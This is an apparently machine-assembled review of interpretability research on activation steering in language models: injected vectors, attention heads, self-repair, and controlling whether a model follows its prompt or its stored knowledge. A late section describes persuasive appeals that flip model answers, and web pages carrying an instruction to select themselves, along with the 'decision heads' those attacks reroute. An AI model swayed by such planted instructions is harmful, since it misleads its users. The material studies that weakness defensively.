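The unanimity may partly come from the exponential in the softmax. If the injection adds 2 points to one token's score and subtracts 2 from another's, it multiplies their weights by 7.39 and 0.14 before rescaling. If the two weights started equal, their total becomes 3.8 times as large. A large disturbance can therefore draw attention to a sentence even if its keys don't move towards the query on average. Repeating the test with random vectors would show how much of the shift depends on the concept.

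Heads shifted attention toward the injected sentence 67–97% of the time in layers 4 to 8, but only 37% of the time on average in layers 20 to 31. The measure ignores the size of the shift, so a head that moved 0.1% of its attention counts as much as one that moved half.

The heads also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Across the network, 59% of heads did better than chance. If that group includes nearly all the heads in layers 3 to 8, it can include only about 56% of the heads above layer 8. A minority of late heads probably accounts for much of the remaining shift.

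The correct answer became easier to decode even as the shift in attention weakened. The researchers projected the last token's residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer and checked whether the highest-scoring sentence number was correct. It was correct in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Once heads have copied the location to the last token, the model can answer even if they stop attending to the injected sentence.

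### Why late injections fail

In the main version of the task, the model had to say which of ten sentences had received the vector. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 and 65% at layer 4, but was at or below chance for injections at layers 11 to 20. *Detecting the Disturbance* suggests that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that the network washes the vector out before it can affect the output.

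The second reason is hard to defend. A late vector passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, so attenuation alone should make early injections fail. Suppose every layer removes 10% of what remains. A vector injected at layer 2 would pass through 29 more layers and reach the output with 5% of its size, while one injected at layer 20 would keep 31%.

Another possible cause is that the edits differed in relative strength across layers, because the study used the same vector lengths, from 2 to 20, at every layer. The best results the paper quotes used a strength of 5 at layers 2 and 3, and 8 at layer 4. This fits the explanation, but three layers are too few to establish a trend.

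But strength is probably not the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues scaled their vectors to the activations, and early injections, which could still reach the router heads, worked best in their tests too. This supports the first reason, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy had already collapsed at layer 11, since the router head in Llama-3.1-8B was in layer 17. Repeating the ten-sentence test at equal relative strength would show how much of the early collapse comes from weaker edits.

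### Different vectors with a similar effect at the end

A vector can also keep its effect without turning into the vector that works best at a later layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors to improve a model's answers to maths problems. Each training run added one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers.

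| Layer with the vector (counted from zero) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3 |
| One of layers 0–22 | 35.1–40.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 |
| 24 | 21.1 |
| 25 | 38.2 |
| 26 | 36.9 |
| 27 (last) | 29.4 |
| All layers | 42.9 |

An early vector does not turn into the vector trained for a later layer as it moves up through the model, so this does not explain why most layers work about equally well. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift that an early vector causes at each later layer with that layer's own vector. For the vector at layer 14, the cosine similarity was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17 and 0.11 at layer 20. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a small overlap remains at layer 20.

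The shifts became more alike at the end of the network. After the last layer, the average shifts caused by vectors at layers 0 to 26 had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, while the average shift caused by the vector at layer 27 had a similarity of about 0.21 with the others.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, at right angles to the original ones, and these did worse, which shows that direction matters within a layer. This doesn't test whether a shift arriving from a lower layer uses a different mechanism, because that shift isn't one of the newly trained vectors. The similarity at the end suggests that the paths differ more than their results.

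Training a vector to act just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the accuracy lost at layers 23 and 24. A layer may therefore score poorly in a sweep because a single step in the next layer blocks the edit.

The last two layers are easier to analyse because little or nothing comes after them. The vector at layer 27 mostly raises the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's gain.

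The vector at layer 26 passes through only one more layer. It kept over half of its gain when it skipped that layer's attention block. Also adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any one head's queries or keys had little effect.

This part of the gain, like most of the refusal effect, comes through the values and doesn't require attention to shift. A vector trained to act only after the attention block even reached 38.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single head or projection explained the gain, but a vector placed after the attention block (19.9%) again did about as well as one placed before it (20.1%).

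### Adding a vector and then subtracting it

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether later layers still need an added vector by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between have already turned the vector into a lasting change, the model should still give the changed answer after the subtraction.

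The researchers used function vectors, which make a model perform a task that its prompt doesn't properly define. For example, a prompt gives ten English words with their Spanish translations and asks for the translation of an eleventh. In a shuffled version, each English word has another word's translation, so the examples no longer show the task. The researchers averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over 45 correct prompts. They then multiplied the result by a chosen coefficient and added it to the residual stream at the last token of a shuffled prompt.

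The test covered Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). Seven vectors in each model steered clearly enough to use. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest layer at which subtraction left much of the effect intact ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama.

Shih and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the model quickly turns an early vector into a lasting representation of the task. The late survival isn't clean evidence for one either, because comparison vectors of the same size began to affect the answer after subtraction at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. By the time the task-specific effect survived, the layers in between were already turning other large disturbances into changes in the answer.

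Subtracting $s$ can also remove too much. By the formula for $\Delta x^\ell$, the subtraction leaves only the changes in what the intermediate layers wrote, so it overshoots if those layers had already cancelled part of the vector. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the intermediate layers have written −6 along its direction, leaving 4. Subtracting 10 gives −6, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. That reversed push could make the effect disappear even if the model no longer needed the original vector.

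An experimenter can avoid this by subtracting only the part that remains, $p_\ell\, s$, instead of the whole vector. If the effect still disappears, later layers depend on the added direction. Shih and colleagues subtracted the whole vector, so the exact layers they report may depend on how much of it the model had already cancelled.

### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues also asked whether a function vector recreates the activation that a correct prompt would produce. For each model, they chose one task and one layer where steering worked well: changing verbs from present to past tense at layer 7 in Qwen, and translating English to Spanish at layer 8 in Llama.

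For 64 new prompts in each model, they measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they copied the last token's residual stream from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later layer, which made the model prefer the right answer on every prompt. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the reference's effect.

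| Intervention at the last token | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, scaled to the function vector | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
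| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled to the natural length. Successful steering at these layers therefore does not work by restoring the activation that a correct prompt produces there.

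However, the figures of 77 and 26 depend on the chosen layers. The heads that supply the function vectors lie several layers above the injection point. At layers 7 and 8, the last token may have gathered little information about the task, in which case the natural change would be small and copying the correct activation there would transfer little. Later heads would still read the shuffled examples after the copy, because the experiment changed only the last token.

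A fairer test of whether steering resembles ordinary processing would measure the natural change at the layers where those heads write. It would also show whether the ratio falls when the vector is added at the depth it comes from.

### Whether the surviving effect is specific

An edit's effect can reach the output and still have little to do with the intended behaviour. In Qwen, another task's function vector worked at least as well as the intended task's, while in Llama only the intended task's vector had a clear effect. The experiments also used different tasks, layers and edit strengths for the two models, so the difference may not be a general property of either model.

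Shih and colleagues ran another test of whether the vectors simply favour the correct answer. They kept the task the same but had the prompt assign the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%. A vector that favoured the correct answer should have favoured the other label when the assignment was swapped. Instead, the part of the steering effect that depended on the assignment was slightly negative in both models, while another part favoured the same label under either assignment.

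*Detecting the Disturbance* gives the clearest example of a nonspecific effect. The researchers injected a vector into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. After they adjusted for the model's general preference for "no", the strongest injections at layer 0 gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%.

As a control, they then made the same injections before factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0, the strongest injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 in the detection test and 3.22 in the control. The two shifts matched almost exactly at every layer and strength, so the vector made "yes" more likely whatever the question was.

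This bias cannot explain the ten-sentence results, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular sentence. Because of the bias, though, a survival test needs an unrelated question with the same possible answers.

### An edit that later steps use

Shih and colleagues contrast their function vectors with an edit that later computation clearly uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. Two versions of the task, $Q_8$ and $D_8$, use different rules for updating the hidden bit.

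At layer 12, the researchers shifted the residual stream at the token that gives the current hidden bit. They shifted it by the average difference between the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 directions, and left the written token unchanged. If the model used the edited value, it would apply the next move to the changed state and write the resulting bit.

The edit had the intended effect in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 91% in $D_8$, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. The result also changed with the next move, so the edit did more than promote one fixed answer. The test also worked in Mistral-7B. In models that had learned only to give the final answer, results stayed at chance, although the bit was just as readable at the edited token.

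To find how the edit reached the answer, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens at particular layers. In $Q_8$, almost all of the effect passed through one connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit. Blocking this connection removed 94% of the preference for the edited state, while blocking the same position from reading the visible part of the state in that layer had almost no effect.

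In this task, the edit therefore remained usable at its own token for ten layers, until attention at layer 22 read it. In $D_8$, the same connection accounted for only 24%, and blocking four connections at layers 19, 22, 23 and 25 removed an average of 68.7%. How long an edit must last can depend on the rule the model applies to it.

In the $Q_8$ model, a function vector produced a similar result by changing the stream differently. It gave the intended next bit in 64.3% of new cases, but its update was 2.19 times as large as the direct edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.25. Later layers might still turn one edit into the other, but this comparison did not test that.

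The researchers then let the model write the whole sequence itself and edited one of the tokens it wrote. They kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, which were 46% of runs in $Q_8$ and 77% in $D_8$.

| Result after one edit | $Q_8$ (%) | $D_8$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 66.0 | 90.2 |
| Final answer follows the edited state | 72.3 | 84.5 |

An edit can affect a final answer many tokens later even if the model has stopped using the edited activation. Once the model has written out a changed state, the text carries the change forward. An experimenter could separate the two routes by replacing the changed word with the original while keeping the edited activation in the cache. If the answer then returns to normal, the effect had persisted through the text.

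### Self-repair after a removal

Later layers can also hide the effect of removing a component. Researchers first described this in GPT-2 Small, where "backup" heads took over when other heads were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then measured it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts.

One study replaced an attention layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts, and measured how much each later layer directly added to the score of the model's top answer before and after the replacement. In the study's examples, the replacement made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less.

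At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 2 points and later layers restore 70% of that, removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, less than a third of its contribution. McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without switching parts off at random, so they could also rule out the earlier work's explanation that models learn to cope with missing parts through such training.

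Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 points, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

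Researchers have found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's score. Because of this variation, no single percentage can correct the result of a knockout.

Some of the repair requires no response from later heads or MLPs. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, and the last normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the stream's scaling factors before and after the removal, and no later head or MLP responds, the correct token's score changes by

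$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Scaling up the rest of the stream by 2% has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

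Both studies removed components, so their percentages don't apply directly to added vectors. An added vector often increases the norm of the residual stream, in which case normalisation scales down the existing contributions. The decaying projection in *Detecting the Disturbance* suggests that later layers can also write in the opposite direction to an added vector, but that study did not identify the heads or MLPs responsible.

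### How to measure each kind of survival

A short set of tests can separate the added direction, the shift in attention and the effect on the output:

1. Choose injection layers and set the vector to the same relative strength at each one. Run the model with and without it on identical text.
2. At every later layer, record the remaining share $p_\ell$ and the length of $\Delta x^\ell$ divided by the length of the unsteered stream. Do this at the edited tokens and, separately, at the token where the model gives its answer. If the vector went only to other tokens, a change at the answer token must have travelled there through attention.
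3. For each head, record the change in the total attention from the answer token to the edited tokens. Include the token just after them, since the information may have moved there. Give the size of the change as well as the token that gained most.
4. Measure how much the target answer gains over a specific alternative. Ask an unrelated question with the same two answers, and subtract any gain that appears there too.
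5. Subtract the remaining part of the vector, $p_\ell\, s$, at one later layer at a time. Report the first layer where at least half of the effect on the answer survives, along with the result of subtracting the whole vector.
6. Repeat these measurements with random vectors and with a vector for another behaviour, both at the same length.
7. For longer answers, inject the vector at one token only and let the model continue. Then restore the first changed word to the original and let the model continue again from there.

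The first layer in step 5 applies only to the tokens where the experimenter subtracts the vector. If heads have already copied the information to other tokens, subtracting at the edited tokens may not change the answer, even when subtracting at those other tokens would. The experimenter can find where the effect continues by repeating the subtraction at the other tokens, with the shift measured there in place of $s$.

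## Making a model rely on its prompt or on its stored knowledge

If a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital, the model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from its training. Users may want either answer, depending on the application. A model that summarises retrieved documents should follow them unless someone has planted false claims in them. The conflict is convenient to study because the experimenter knows both answers in advance and which tokens contain the false one.

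### Building the task and finding the layers

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, added an instruction to each prompt either to answer only from the context or to ignore it. The two versions of a prompt are otherwise identical, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from the instruction. Their metric, pair accuracy, counts an example only if the model answers both versions correctly, so a model that always copies its answer from the context scores zero.

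The false claims came mainly from paragraphs a language model wrote about 23 kinds of relation, such as capital cities and product makers. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, and its pair accuracy reached 90–95%, depending on the test. With ten worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model reached about 88%.

They then searched for the layers where the instruction takes effect. Trying every combination of 32 layers would take billions of runs, so they used a search whose cost grows in proportion to the number of layers:

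1. Run the prompt with "ignore the context" and save the attention block's output at the last token in every layer.
2. Run the same prompt with the opposite instruction, but insert the saved outputs in layers 0 to $n$. Raise $n$ until "Paris" reaches a probability of 85% at some layer.
3. Drop layers from the bottom of this range for as long as the probability stays high.
4. If later layers push "Paris" down again, insert their saved outputs too, until "Paris" beats "London" by 30 percentage points at the output.

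The answer at an intermediate layer was read by having the model itself translate that layer's vector into a token. Inserting the outputs of layers 12 to 16 switched the answer in either direction between the one in the prompt and the one from stored knowledge.

To find out whether these layers carried the instruction or the answer itself, Minder and colleagues repeated the search with prompts that had the same instruction but different answers. The recalled answer depended on layers 13 to 18 and layer 24, while the copied answer mostly arrived after layer 24. The model had therefore selected copying well before it retrieved the name to copy.

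They also checked whether the last token's MLPs supply the recalled answer. Inserting the MLP outputs of all layers raised that answer's probability to at most 54%, while inserting the attention outputs of only seven layers raised it to 86%. This fits the knockout results on factual recall, in which attention brought the fact to the last token.

### One direction that sets the source

Minder and colleagues next looked for a single direction $u$ in the last token's residual stream after layer 16, the top of the range they had found. They copied only the component along $u$ from one run into a run with the opposite instruction, and trained $u$ so that the second run gave the first run's answer. The model's weights stayed fixed. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a constant $c$ instead:

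$$\tilde h = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Setting the component to 6 makes Llama follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes Llama answer from memory. The size of the edit depends on the component's starting value for each prompt. Setting it to 6 adds 1 if it starts at 5 and 11 if it starts at −5. Adding a fixed vector would change the component by the same amount in both cases, which might push it too far in one of them.

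With this edit and no instruction, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. The same direction also worked in the instruct model before fine-tuning, giving 73% without any examples. This was far higher than the model's accuracy with written instructions, so fine-tuning can't have created the direction. The base model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples but did very well with ten examples in the prompt.

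The direction has only been shown to transfer between versions of the same model. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each needed their own direction, with values of 150 and −100 in Gemma and −5 and 5 in Mistral. The opposite signs don't indicate a difference between the models, because $u$ and $-u$ describe the same line. The sizes are hard to compare because Gemma's residual stream may have a larger norm, and the paper doesn't report the norms.

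Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.91) with how far apart the two instructions pushed the component. Steering also transferred to arithmetic and to questions that need an extra reasoning step, but it worked best when the model could copy the answer directly. For example, the models did better when the prompt stated that (5+1)/2 equals 7 than when it stated only that 5+1 equals 8 and they had to do the division.

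Minder and colleagues did not run the freezing test. Their edit changes only the last token, so the keys and values of all earlier tokens stay the same. The edit can make the last token fetch a different name from those tokens only by changing where its heads attend. Since "London" mostly arrives after layer 24, freezing the attention patterns above layer 16 should remove much of the shift towards copying. It should remove less of the shift towards recall, because part of the recalled answer may already be in the last token's residual stream by layer 16.

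### A vector from relevant and irrelevant sentences

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built their vector without fine-tuning or training. They object that the single direction controls only the general choice between the prompt and stored knowledge, whereas their own edits target particular tokens in the prompt.

They collected 7,642 examples from 27 kinds of relation. For each one, GPT-5 mini wrote two short sentences containing the same false answer. If the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence:

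$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{relevant}}$$

Farahani and colleagues computed $v_\ell$ at three places: the false answer tokens, the subject tokens, and the last token of the prompt. They then added $\alpha v_\ell$ at the same place in new prompts, one layer at a time. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the sentence as irrelevant and answer from its stored knowledge, while a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy the answer from the sentence.

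The two directions needed different prompts. To test recall, the prompt included the false answer in an authoritative statement, such as "According to records, she was born in Turkey". Without steering, the models nearly always copied it. To test copying, the false answer appeared in a vague sentence, such as "Official logs include the Turkey entry", which the models normally ignored. Every prompt included an instruction to copy the answer if the context contained it, and otherwise to use the model's own knowledge.

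The tests covered two decoder-only models, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, and one encoder-decoder model, T5Gemma 2B. The questions were about people, places and works, and came from two benchmarks, PopQA and EntityQuestions. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the intended one at the best layer, with the vector added to the false answer's tokens. The coefficient was 30 for recall and −3 for copying.

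| Model and order of the prompt | Recall, PopQA (%) | Recall, EntityQuestions (%) | Copying, PopQA (%) | Copying, EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, question first | 66 | 53 | 34 | 38 |
| T5Gemma 2B, question first | 74 | 74 | 46 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 1B, question first | 25 | 36 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, context first | 54 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| T5Gemma 2B, context first | 70 | 68 | 21 | 31 |
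| OLMo 2 1B, context first | 52 | 54 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these figures differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions, 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA, and 73% instead of 74% for T5Gemma's recall on PopQA.

When the question came first, the vector restored recall most often if it was added early, at layer 6 in Gemma, 2 or 3 in T5Gemma, and 2 or 5 in OLMo. Copying worked best at layer 12 in Gemma, 10 in T5Gemma, and 5 in OLMo. A coefficient of 1 was too weak to steer the model in either direction. At 100, the text broke down but often still overlapped heavily with the intended answer, so a sweep scored only by overlap could have selected an unusable coefficient.

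### What changed inside the model

To trace the effect, Farahani and colleagues measured three things in prompts where the subject and both answers were single tokens:

- **Attention:** the highest weight that any head gave to the false answer, and the highest that any head gave to the subject.
- **MLPs:** how much each layer's MLP output favoured the true or the false answer when projected onto the vocabulary.
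- **Probabilities:** which answer the last token's residual stream favoured after each layer.

The main example uses Gemma on 1,434 PopQA questions, with the context placed first. Adding the recall vector to the false answer's token changed attention to that token at once. Attention to it then fell in later layers, while attention to the subject rose. The last token then switched from the false answer to the true one. The MLPs' support for the true answer rose only slightly, and the evidence for this rise was statistically weak. Adding the vector at the subject or the last token changed attention much less.

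When the intervention pushed the model towards copying, the heads shifted towards the false answer and the MLPs then promoted it. Farahani and colleagues report that this worked from all three places. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's exact-match rate of 3% when the context came first, unless the false answer became more probable but usually still wasn't the model's answer.

Taking the maximum over heads can reveal a strong shift in one head but hide opposite shifts in others. The measurements also don't show whether the shift in attention caused the new answer. An edit to the false answer's token changes its value as well as its key, so later heads could attend to the token as much as before but copy something different from it.

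### Is copying really easier to induce?

Farahani and colleagues conclude that making a model copy from its prompt is easier than making it recall stored knowledge. Copying needed a coefficient only a tenth as large, barely raised perplexity, and worked at any of the three places tested. Recall worked only at the false answer's tokens and raised perplexity sharply.

They explain the difference by arguing that an edit that promotes copying strengthens a route the prompt already provides, while an edit that restores recall must break the heads' attention to a false answer. By the last token, they argue, the model has already incorporated that answer. Vectors applied at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the true answer.

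The location of the answers may partly explain this. A head can copy an answer by reading one name in the prompt, but to recall a fact the model must stop using that name and extract the fact from the subject's tokens, as in Geva and colleagues' knockouts.

Inducing copying is "easier" here only in the sense that it takes less intervention. Restoring recall succeeded more often in all twelve comparisons in the table. The two tests also start from different prompts, so a vague sentence that is hard to copy from could lower the copying scores regardless of the vector's effect.

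The coefficient of 30 is a more basic problem, because it makes the injected vector 30 times as long as the average difference between irrelevant and relevant sentences. Shih and colleagues' function vectors were similarly oversized, at 26 and 77 times the natural change. After normalisation, an addition of that size could leave little of the token's original content. If the false answer becomes unreadable, a model told to use its own knowledge when the context has no answer will do so even if the vector carries no signal about which source to trust.

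This explanation would also account for why the edit had to hit the false answer's own tokens and why it worked best in early layers, before other tokens had attended to the name. The paper's main text doesn't report a control that would test it, such as adding a random vector of the same length to those tokens. If recall came back just as often with the random vector, the paper's result would show only that damaging a name stops the model from copying it. This objection applies less to the copying results, because a model can't copy a name that the edit has destroyed.

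Editing only the last token can also work. Minder and colleagues did this and reached a pair accuracy of 83%, which means the edit succeeded in at least 83% of cases both toward the prompt and toward stored knowledge. Their model was larger, and they trained the vector for its effect on the answer instead of averaging activations. The asymmetry may therefore depend as much on how the vector was built as on whether the model is copying or recalling.

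### What text alone does to the heads

A persuasive passage can also make a model abandon a correct answer and shift from its stored knowledge to its prompt, with no edit to its activations. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the prompt argued for a wrong answer before listing four options. The study used 489 questions, with nine appeals for each: three logical, three emotional and three based on credibility. Among questions that the models otherwise answered correctly, the appeals produced wrong answers in 34% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, 47% for Llama 3 8B, 54% for Qwen3 4B and 63% for OLMo 2 7B.

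To find the heads responsible, Sun and colleagues ran each question with a neutral sentence in place of the appeal. They copied one head's output at a time from the neutral run into the run with the appeal and measured how much the correct option's probability rose. They used only cases where the model had clearly switched to the promoted option, between 142 and 483 per model. In a second test, they copied only the head's attention pattern over the options and kept its values from the run with the appeal.

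| Model and head | Whole output copied (points) | Only the attention pattern copied (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |

The attention pattern alone gave 70–89% of the recovery that the whole output gave. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, no other head recovered as much as 13 points. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen, where a third head recovered 21.9 points.

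Sun and colleagues call these decision heads, although their OV circuits only copy whichever option the heads attend to. Changing where the heads attend therefore changes the answer.

In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the layers match those of the router heads in Zou and colleagues' injection task, although Zou and colleagues used a later version of Llama, 3.1. In both tasks, the model must pick one labelled item from a list. The same heads may serve both purposes, and comparing head numbers could test this.

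An appeal changes an option's key, which draws these heads to the option. For each decision head, Sun and colleagues searched for one direction in the query token and one in the option tokens that together best reproduce the head's attention scores. They then removed the option direction from all the keys and added it back at the end of one option, at a strength of 8 standard deviations. Llama picked that option 55.7% of the time and Gemma 75.9%, compared with the 25% expected if the choice were unrelated to the edit. Adding the direction to the values, or a random direction to the keys, left Llama at about 25%.

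The change in the keys comes from heads several layers earlier, which read the appeal's keywords and pass information to the option tokens. Sun and colleagues showed this by patching the earlier layers' attention outputs at those tokens, which changed the answers. When they held the decision heads' attention patterns fixed during the patching, most of this effect on the answers disappeared. Copying just the patterns into a fresh run reproduced much of the effect.

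Persuasion therefore works mainly by rerouting attention in this task, but the task favours that result because both the true and the false answer are among the options. "Recalling" the truth can then mean attending to the right line of the prompt. When the prompt contains only "London", no head can retrieve "Paris" by attending to it. Torop and colleagues similarly found that query steering worked best where the correct answer was already in the text.

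Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and changed only 4–5% of the answers that had been correct without an appeal. The side effects were larger when the models chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it. The correction made them choose that page 29 to 47 points less often, but it also changed 18–32% of their choices when no page contained such an instruction.

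### Choices made and checks missing

The table compares the main interventions. "Not reported" means that the paper's main text gives no result for that check.

| Choice or check | Minder and colleagues | Farahani and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they found the layer | Swapped attention outputs between prompts with opposite instructions | Compared answers across layers | Copied one head's output at a time from a neutral run |
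| Layer | 16 of 32 in Llama | 2–6 for recall and 5–12 for copying, question first | 17 in Llama, 29 in Gemma, 18 in OLMo, 24 in Qwen |
| Place of the edit | Residual stream at the last token | Residual stream at the false answer, subject or last token | Decision heads' keys at the end of one option |
| Strength | Component set to 6 or −6 in Llama | 30 or −3 times the mean difference | 8 standard deviations |
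| Strength relative to the activation's length | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Separate data for choosing settings | Yes, for the values of $c$ | For the vector only | For the direction only |
| Random vector of the same size | Not reported | Not reported | Run, almost no effect |
| Attention patterns frozen or copied alone | Not reported | Not reported | Run, patterns carried most of the effect |
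| Vector added, then subtracted at a later layer | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply, since no vector enters the residual stream |
| Fluency | Not reported | Perplexity, with sharp rises for recall | Does not apply to one-letter answers |
| Answers when there is no conflict | Not reported | Not reported | Run for the trained correction only |
| Unrelated abilities | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
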